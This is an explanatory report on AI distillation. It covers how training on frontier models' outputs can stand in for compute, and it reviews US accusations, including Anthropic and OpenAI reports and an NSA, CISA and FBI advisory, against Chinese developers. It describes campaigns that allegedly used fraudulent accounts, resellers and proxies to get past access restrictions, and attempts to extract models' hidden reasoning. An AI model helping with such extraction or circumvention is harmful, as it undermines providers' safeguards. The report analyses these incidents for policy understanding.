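# Training on Leading AI Models' Outputs as a Substitute for Computing Power

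## What is distillation, and why could it stand in for computing power?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distill their own models, often to make a small, cheap version of a large one. It becomes a policy question when the teacher belongs to a competitor. A company that can buy a rival's answers may need fewer chips, and American developers accuse several Chinese ones of using distillation this way. Whether distillation can stand in for computing power depends on how much computing power each stage of developing a model uses, and how much of it a rival's answers can replace.

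### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the parameters to improve these probabilities.

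In pre-training, the first stage, a developer runs trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code through the network and adjusts its parameters so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes, and a common rule of thumb estimates it at six per parameter per token. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The pre-trained model can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

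Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same procedure to example questions, each followed by the response the developer wants. The training itself takes little compute. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay from a newsletter on AI research, gives 20 billion tokens as the size of an SFT dataset for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Training the 30-billion-parameter model above on that much text would take about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the pre-training compute. The harder part is getting good answers to train on, which a stronger model can supply.

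In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks such as solving a maths problem or repairing software. A checking program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the compute goes into generating the attempts. Interconnects stresses that the attempts must be on-policy, meaning that the model being trained writes them itself; text from any other model is off-policy. RL corrects what a model already tends to do, and another model's attempts reflect different tendencies. A developer with few chips therefore cannot simply replace this stage with outputs bought from a rival.

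All of this describes the final training run, which produces the released model, but most of the money goes elsewhere. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate OpenAI's 2024 R&D compute spending at about $5 billion, which covers chips used to make models but not to serve customers. Final training runs took 9.6% of that. They took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai (also called Zhipu), two Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text that a model writes) and unreleased models. These percentages measure spending, and experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the computation because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

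### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

The original form of distillation requires the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible answer, as well as the answer it ranks highest. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wanted to compress large, slow models into ones small and fast enough to serve many users. They trained the student model to match both the teacher's probabilities, called soft targets, and the correct label, called the hard target. The soft targets help because even the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. For example, an image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being a carrot, and the ratio between the two reflects how the model generalises.

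Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so the method first flattens them with a setting called temperature, T. If zᵢ is the network's raw score (its logit) for answer i, the probability is

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T).

Models normally run at T = 1. At T = 20, odds of a million to one shrink to about two to one, and the student can learn from them. Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's soft targets at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected one setting that made the student answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, although it had learned about 3s only from the large network's probabilities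 for images of other digits.

The same contrast exists in language. Suppose the text so far is "Fever, cough and aching muscles suggest", and treat each word as one token. The teacher writes "influenza". The targets for the student then depend on what its developer can get hold of:

| Next word | Target if the developer has the teacher's probabilities | Target if it has only the written answer |
|---|---|---|
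| influenza | 0.55 | 1 |
| pneumonia | 0.30 | 0 |
| bronchitis | 0.1499 | 0 |
| fracture | 0.0001 | 0 |

In logit distillation, the student sees the teacher's full probabilities, so one example is enough to show that pneumonia is a serious candidate and a fracture is not. If the student sees only the written answer, both count as wrong. The developer could ask the same question many times, and the answers would gradually reproduce the teacher's proportions, with influenza in 55% of them and pneumonia in 30%. Text samples therefore push the student towards the same target, but with a good deal of noise. "Fracture" would appear only about once in 10,000 answers, so it is impractical to learn such small probabilities from text.

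Outsiders normally get only the text a frontier model produces. A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given date, and outsiders use it through an API (application programming interface), a paid connection over which a customer's software sends a request and receives a response. The response contains the chosen tokens but not the full probabilities, which would be a list of perhaps a hundred thousand numbers for each token. Customers rarely need that list, and providing it would make copying easier. Some services have offered the probabilities of a few top candidates, but according to Interconnects, API models do not expose what the technical form of distillation requires. Developers can use that form if they own the teacher or can download its parameters. Even the text that API customers receive can be incomplete, since many providers hide or summarise the reasoning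 trace, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer.

In everyday usage, "distillation" now mostly means training on a stronger model's text outputs, because those are what developers can usually access. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, calls this usage an abuse of the original term. Even so, this is the form of distillation that matters for competition between companies.

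### What a trailing developer could avoid paying for

A leading developer spends heavily to find out how to make a model that does something well, such as repairing software. Each answer from the finished model is a sample of that behaviour. A trailing developer, one whose best model is behind the frontier, can buy samples for a small fee and train on them. Interconnects calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute", which fits companies that have money but cannot get chips, because the provider's chips generate the text. API access is also pay-as-you-go, while owning a cluster requires a large upfront commitment. However, the buyer's savings depend on the kind of cost.

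Distillation could most obviously save computing power in final training runs, but the saving is partial because the trailing developer still needs a pre-trained model to fine-tune. That model may be smaller, or need less training, if good examples bring out abilities that would otherwise have required a bigger run. By the estimates above, final runs also account for only a tenth to a quarter of R&D compute spending.

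Failed experiments use much more compute. A leader has to try many ideas at scale to learn which ones work, and a follower that learns the result can skip some of the trying. It is unclear how much purchased answers help with this, because they show what a finished model does but give only hints about how its developer trained it. Denain and Wu reason that companies learning from the frontier should put a larger share of their R&D compute into final runs. MiniMax's share of 22.6% fits that prediction, but it falls to about 12% if its video models are left out, and Z.ai's 12.3% does not fit. Denain and Wu acknowledge that data from three companies, with wide error bars, cannot settle the question. Even a clear pattern would not isolate the effect of distillation, because followers can also skip experiments by learning from publications and rumours, or just by knowing that something is possible.

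Distillation replaces computing power most directly in the production of synthetic data, which requires running a strong model for a long time to write, grade or clean up training text. According to Interconnects, the Olmo 3 team used millions of hours of chip time on an American supercomputer, plus cloud credits, for synthetic data because it had no equivalent chips of its own. A company that sends this work to a rival's API moves the computing onto the rival's chips and probably gets better text than its own model could write.

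Developers pay doctors, programmers and mathematicians to write example answers and to judge a model's attempts. A frontier model can do part of that work, though some training data still has to come from humans. Using a frontier model this way saves money and time but hardly any computing power, so these savings do not belong in an estimate of compute saved.

### The size of the gap

In 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, spent over ten times more on compute than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers over the full year, compared with $142 million and $38 million for MiniMax over nine months, and $183 million and $9 million for Zhipu over six. If the Chinese companies' spending is scaled up to a full year, Anthropic spent about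 11 times as much on all compute and about 7 times as much on R&D compute, which is the more relevant number for making models. Anthropic's figures come from press reports of its projections, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. MiniMax and Zhipu are also young companies that do not represent the whole Chinese industry, which includes far larger firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance.

Anthropic, the leader, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That is more than the 2025 figures above show for the whole year.

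Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share lower, at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggling through 2025 brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of its total compute.

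Much of this gap results from deliberate policy. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) describes how US export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the high-bandwidth memory they use, and the equipment for making them. American and Taiwanese rules also limit TSMC's production of advanced chips for mainland Chinese companies. TSMC is the leading contract chipmaker.

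US chip export controls are meant to preserve an American lead in AI by keeping computing power scarce in China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* defends them for this reason, and warns that large sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would help Chinese laboratories catch up with leading American models. But the controls leave gaps. A newer US rule allows exports of H200-class chips under licence, provided they do not reduce supply to American customers, and IFP, a Washington think tank, estimates that it could permit up to one million chips. Chinese customers are also generally allowed to rent computing power outside China, though Epoch AI notes that restrictions on end use and sanctions lists can limit this. Distillation is another gap, because a company can receive a model's text without possessing the chips that generated it.

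Two quantities make it possible to compare distillation with a shipment of hardware. The compute-saving factor is how many times more compute a developer would need to reach the same capability without distillation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by that factor and by similar factors for other efficiency gains, such as better algorithms. If a developer uses distillation to reach a capability with 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 3 × 10²⁵, its compute-saving factor is 3 and its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

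Against a rival with ten times the chips, a threefold saving in compute would cut the effective gap to a little over three times, but only if, as Epoch AI points out, the technique helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If both adopt the same algorithm and benefit equally, the gap stays tenfold. Distillation from a rival seems to meet this condition, because the leader has no stronger outside model to distil from. But leaders also distil, sometimes from internal models that no customer can reach, so the full factor overstates the follower's relative gain. A threefold saving on a final training run is also worth much less to a company than a threefold saving on all its R&D compute.

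## Do trailing developers train on frontier models' outputs?

Some Chinese developers train on American models' outputs, as their own researchers have reported in published papers. It is harder to establish how much the leading Chinese companies collect and how much their best models depend on those outputs. The largest figures come from the US government and from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the companies they accuse. Outsiders cannot audit those figures.

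### The accusations in order

OpenAI made the first prominent accusation in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but did not publish the evidence. It made a more specific claim in a February 2026 letter to the House Select Committee on China. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

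Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the first detailed numbers. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's response) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and alleged that the three companies had used resellers. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for about 1%.

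In a White House memo on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that these entities used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection. According to TechRadar, the State Department also sent a cable that asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments and mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

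In June, Anthropic blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory for the largest distillation campaign it had yet found, which it put at 28.8 million exchanges. It made the accusation in a letter that Reuters had seen, which Chen and Zhang (2026) describe in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that in July the White House science office accused Moonshot of using Claude data to improve its new model, Kimi K3.

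On 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed American models that each had allegedly distilled. StepFun, for example, allegedly used several Claude and GPT models to improve the coding of its Step 4 model. For Z.ai, the agencies listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies also called DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of data acquired by distillation, but they did not estimate that cost.

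Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), also published in September, reports the largest volumes. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, and it attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. On 30 September, OpenAI said that people associated with Moonshot were central to an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware gives the dates and figures from OpenAI's post in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

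| Company | Accuser and date of claim | Period of activity | Alleged volume | Alleged target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | OpenAI, January 2025 and February 2026 | Not given | Not given | Outputs of OpenAI's models |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | Over 150,000 exchanges | Claude: reasoning, grading, answers on censored topics |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Claude: reasoning, tool use, coding, vision |
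| MiniMax | Anthropic, February 2026 | Not given | Over 13 million exchanges | Claude: coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Anthropic's letter, June 2026 | Not given | 28.8 million exchanges | Claude |
| Moonshot | White House science office, July 2026 | Not given | Not given | Claude data for Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Z.ai | NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | Late 2024 to mid-2026 | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, all six together | Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models |
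| Alibaba | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million exchanges | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7: reasoning, software engineering |
| Moonshot | Anthropic, September 2026 | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million exchanges | Claude, mostly Opus: reasoning |
| DeepSeek | Anthropic, September 2026 | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million exchanges | Claude Opus: reasoning |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Anthropic, September 2026 | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Claude Opus: reasoning, grading |
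| Xiaomi | Anthropic, September 2026 | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 exchanges | Claude: coding sessions |
| SenseTime, MiniMax | Anthropic, September 2026 | Not given | Not given | Transcripts of other users' exchanges |
| People linked to Moonshot, and possibly others | OpenAI, September 2026 | 1 to 28 July 2026 | 16,000 requests on the two peak days | Hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models |

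Adding these rows together would probably count some exchanges twice, because Anthropic's June letter and September report both cover Alibaba. The agencies' totals may also include activity that Anthropic had already reported. Comparing companies' totals is misleading because the periods differ in length. Alibaba's total is over 12 times DeepSeek's, but it covers three months rather than 14 days, and Alibaba's daily average was only about twice DeepSeek's (1.6 million exchanges against 0.9 million). Projecting DeepSeek's 14 days over a year would also be wrong, since Anthropic may have reported that period because it was unusually busy.

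OpenAI and Anthropic also counted different things. OpenAI counted only requests that used a particular technique for exposing hidden reasoning, while Anthropic counted all the traffic it attributed to a campaign. Moonshot could have sent OpenAI far more than 16,000 requests, since OpenAI left out any that didn't use the technique. It could also have sent far fewer, since OpenAI did not attribute all 16,000 to Moonshot.

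### How the accusers traced the activity

Anthropic attributed the campaigns in its February report by comparing IP addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. If those matches are right, the traffic is unlikely to have come from unrelated customers.

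The pattern of requests was another clue. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on a single prompt, all exercising the same narrow skill. One request for a careful data analysis is ordinary, but a business that uses Claude for its own work would normally send more varied requests.

Anthropic attributed this campaign to MiniMax partly because its timing matched the company's public product plans. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. The switch alone is weak evidence, since an ordinary customer might also move quickly to a better model, but combined with 13 million exchanges concentrated on coding and tool use, it looks much more like data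 collection.

Resellers make attribution harder. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports that professors, students, software developers and hobbyists in China all use them, often paying 70% to 90% less than the official price. Anthropic describes one reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated requests. In its September report, Anthropic says that some of the accounts it linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. The accuracy of the 151 million exchanges figure therefore depends on Anthropic's method for separating one company's requests from another's, which it has not published.

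Resellers can also make the totals too low. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for computer vision, trained on transcripts that it bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that logged their customers' conversations with Claude. Such purchases don't show up as SenseTime's activity in Anthropic's traffic, because the requests came from the intermediaries' customers.

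Anthropic also says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own resale service. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created the service to collect users' exchanges with those models. That is plausible, but the evidence Anthropic describes is the selection of models, and a reseller might offer the same selection because customers in China want American models and cannot buy them directly.

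### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic and OpenAI have not released the logs behind their claims. Releasing them would expose customers' data and show distillers how to avoid detection. But without the logs, readers have to trust the companies about who sent each request, how many innocent accounts they misclassified, and what they counted as part of a campaign.

Even an accurate count of exchanges would not give the number of training examples. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. Anthropic observed almost 300,000 such requests in one ten-day period, and says that Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges. Moonshot may have used the rest only to serve customers. Z.ai had over 3 million exchanges in ten days, but used most of them to clean up text it had already collected.

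OpenAI left out even more about the July campaign. Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, identify the models targeted or say how many of the more than 4,000 users at the peak had links to Moonshot. According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI later found over 15,000 users sending similar prompts but could not tell whether they all belonged to the same operation. The campaign peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, so anything the operators obtained on those days could not have helped train the released version. The smaller volume of requests that began on 1 July might have.

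Independent researchers have confirmed one part of the allegations. LawAI, an organisation that studies law and AI, had argued in a commentary that there was no evidence of distillers obtaining full hidden reasoning. In a paper dated 10 August, security researchers showed that they had recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI confirmed that the weaknesses were real. The researchers ran their tests in early July, when the alleged campaigns were under way, so the extraction that OpenAI and Anthropic describe was technically possible at the time. The paper does not show who else was doing it.

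The federal advisory does not settle the matter. The agencies have intelligence that companies lack, but they published little of the evidence behind their conclusions, and some of what they published repeats Anthropic's earlier claims. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists MiniMax's 24-hour switch among the advisory's examples and notes that the agencies cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. To that extent, the advisory does not independently confirm what Anthropic reported.

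One of the advisory's lists also conflicts with the models' release dates. NSA, CISA and FBI write that between late 2024 and mid-2025, DeepSeek distilled a group of American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 is built. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were still not public in the period given, so the list cannot be accurate as written. It is also not evidence about the original R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous.

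The two main sources also do not support each other on Kimi K3. The agencies state that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5, reported in the same month that only one distillation case involved a model of that class, and the case it describes is an attempt that Z.ai abandoned. Its account of Moonshot mentions mainly Opus models. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacked or left out.

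The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and used its February report to defend them. Rapid Chinese progress could suggest that the controls have failed, but Anthropic argued that this progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic and OpenAI both lose business to cheaper Chinese models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* notes that both are preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a reason to persuade investors that rivals cannot match them unaided. The government has a stake too, since the advisory is part of a wider policy effort against distillation.

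These motives are a good reason to doubt the broader conclusions, such as how much Chinese progress depends on distillation, but a weaker reason to doubt that the traffic existed. OpenAI and Anthropic describe similar behaviour on their separate services, including similar attempts to expose hidden reasoning in the same month.

### Chinese papers and documents

The best evidence from outside the dispute comes from Chinese researchers. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from China. It concluded, in an article carried by The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies building software to automate it and hiring specialists to prepare the data.

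Three of the papers describe the practice in detail:

- In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in Chinese and English to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
- In April 2025 Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
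- In February 2026 researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Meituan, a food-delivery company, had GPT-4o write plans for AI agents working together on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

In these cases, the researchers themselves reported what they did, so readers don't have to trust an American company's logs. The Alibaba paper matters most because it shows that a leading Chinese developer trained models on OpenAI's outputs more than a year before Anthropic accused the company of doing the same with Claude.

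The papers are limited evidence about frontier development because they are research projects, and their datasets can be tiny. Even if each of the 10,750 examples in the first paper ran to 5,000 tokens, the dataset would total about 54 million tokens, or 0.3% of the supervised fine-tuning data for the open model Olmo 3. None of the three papers shows that a company's flagship model depended on American models' outputs. Companies have little reason to publish that kind of detail, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models.

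A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals to developers who are short of computing power because an American model answers a difficult question once, and the Chinese team can keep the answer and train on it repeatedly. Another person involved told Reuters that Chinese developers have recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests that some in the industry are collecting outputs.

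A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips might still want American models' answers for lack of good training data. The newsletter Interconnected describes a meeting with Chinese researchers who had tried local data vendors and found the data so poor that it wasted their time. The newsletter also argues that China has no advantage in general-purpose text, much of which comes from the internet and office work.

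### Resemblances between models

Training on another model's answers can leave traces in how a model writes. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had produced a text, and it was right about 97% of the time. When they fine-tuned two models on the same chatbot's answers, the two became much harder to tell apart. In March 2025 Copyleaks, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, ran similar classifiers on R1's answers and attributed about 74% of them to OpenAI's models.

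A similar writing style is weak evidence that one model was trained on another's outputs. ChatGPT's writing has been common on the web since 2023, so a model can pick up its style from ordinary web pages without its developer ever querying OpenAI's models. Two companies' models may also write alike because the companies bought data from the same vendor or trained on the same public datasets. Style is also a poor guide to ability, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change how a model writes without changing what it can do. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which is suspicious, but it could have learned this from web pages too.

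Anthropic alleged in September that Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some customers' requests to Claude. If so, anyone testing their models over the internet might have been measuring Claude itself. Researchers can avoid this by downloading the models, where the developer allows it, and running them on their own machines. Stylistic comparison can still help researchers choose between specific explanations, for example if a model's style changes abruptly between versions, but it can't show how much text a developer collected or whether it did so deliberately.

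### What the Chinese side says

DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, and in its replies to the peer reviewers. It said that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3, the model underlying R1, contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly, but said this was not intentional.

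DeepSeek's denial is specific and contradicts the federal advisory. Peer review does not confirm it, because reviewers saw a description of the training data but could not inspect everything DeepSeek had used. Other laboratories later trained capable reasoning models with similar reinforcement learning, so R1's performance does not prove that DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning. The denial covers models from 2024 and 2025, so it does not address Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek was extracting Claude's reasoning in July 2026.

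In July, Moonshot also denied creating Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. Moonshot's denial does not rule out training on some of Claude's answers, because a company could do that and still maintain that distillation did not create its model.

Other companies have mostly stayed silent. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six answered requests for comment. Alibaba did not respond to Chen and Zhang in June either. Tian Feng, the expert they quote against Anthropic, called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months later.

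The Chinese government has both rejected the charges and defended the practice. Its embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, the Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and without legal basis (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry's spokesperson added that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as standard, a US official told Reuters. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no commitments.

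None of these replies disputes a particular account, date or volume. The government's strongest argument is the comparison with American practice, which is partly correct because American developers, including large companies, do learn from Chinese models. Nvidia openly trained its Llama-Nemotron reasoning models on outputs from R1. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Meta was using Alibaba's Qwen, along with open models from Google and OpenAI, to help train a new model.

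However, DeepSeek published R1 for anyone to download under a licence that expressly allows distillation, while the American companies that say their models have been distilled sell access under terms that restrict it. Anthropic also alleges the use of fake identities and stolen payment cards. The comparison still shows that training on a rival's outputs is normal in the industry, which makes it more believable that Chinese companies do it too. There is no comparable evidence that American frontier models rely on Chinese outputs at anything like the scale alleged against Chinese companies.

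### Collection, training and "the core" of development

Strong evidence indicates that Chinese developers, including leading ones, have deliberately collected American models' outputs in large quantities. Published papers show this directly for Alibaba and for university groups. OpenAI and Anthropic each found signs of collection by Moonshot on their own services, and the timing and concentration of requests suggest that MiniMax did it too. Almost all the public evidence about StepFun comes from the federal advisory. The exact volumes are much less certain, because each figure relies on one company's unpublished records.

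Several companies probably also trained on these outputs, though the accusers have to infer more here because an API provider normally cannot see what happens to a response after returning it. Anthropic had more information than usual because some developers allegedly used Claude for later steps as well. Anthropic reports that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation pipeline and monitor training runs, and that Z.ai had it clean and score collected examples. It also alleges that Alibaba converted Claude's reasoning into fine-tuning data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows which versions received the data. The case is weakest for the original R1, because DeepSeek has explicitly denied the claim and the agencies' list of sources does not fit the dates.

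The advisory's largest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company's effort to collect data does not show how much the data improved its models. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, and the agencies cite no such test.

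The claim is possible only where the volume of outputs is large enough. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded just 500 tokens of usable text, the total would be about 75 billion tokens, nearly four times the supervised fine-tuning data for Olmo 3 and enough to matter a great deal in fine-tuning. On the same assumption, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would yield only 75 million tokens, which could improve a few skills but hardly be the core of a frontier model. Trailing developers also do a great deal of other work. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, each spent well over $100 million on R&D compute in part of 2025, according to the Epoch AI estimates given earlier.

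People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered figures. Kratsios acknowledged in his April memo that models made this way do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

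ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be a counterexample. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models, accepting that progress would be slower. Neither the federal advisory nor Anthropic's two reports on distillation name ByteDance among the companies responsible. If the report is right, a Chinese company can build competitive models without distilling American ones. But ByteDance is far larger than MiniMax or Z.ai and can afford more chips, so its example is weak evidence that a smaller company could do the same.

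The claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development is therefore unproven. It could be true of fine-tuning at some companies, particularly for reasoning and coding, which the alleged campaigns targeted most. It is much less plausible for pre-training, which uses far more text than even Alibaba's alleged exchanges are likely to contain.

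## What do developers do with the outputs they collect?

Developers use most of a rival's answers in the later stages of training, when a few billion well-chosen tokens can change how a model behaves. They also use rival models to grade answers, write practice tasks and clean data, and the resulting text may never enter a training set.

### From a prompt to a trained model

A developer starts by choosing questions, and the choice strongly affects how well the trained model performs. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran over 1,000 experiments on how to build a dataset of reasoning examples, mostly with DeepSeek's R1 as the teacher. In one group of experiments, they took 31,600 questions from each of 27 sources of programming problems, collected R1's answers, and fine-tuned a copy of the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the best source scored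 17 points higher, on average, than the one trained on the worst. Mixing the two best sources gave scores about 5 points higher than mixing sixteen.

Companies with many users can take prompts from their own customers. Anthropic alleges that Xiaomi saved developers' coding sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to attract such sessions. Before Anthropic publicly accused Alibaba or Xiaomi, Interconnected had argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack data, while laboratories inside large technology companies can use their parent company's data. The Xiaomi case suggests that a company's own data can also make distillation more useful, because the company can collect Claude's better answers to realistic questions from its customers.

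The developer then collects responses, often several to each question. Guha and colleagues collected 16 per question to get more training data from a limited supply of good questions. After collecting the responses, the developer filters them. To build its own training set for R1, DeepSeek sampled several responses to each reasoning prompt from an intermediate version of the model, kept only the correct ones, and removed reasoning that mixed languages or was hard to read, according to its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). This kind of filtering may matter less than it seems, since Guha and colleagues tried many ways of removing bad answers and none clearly beat keeping all of them. Selecting harder questions raised scores by 4 to 6 points over selecting questions at random.

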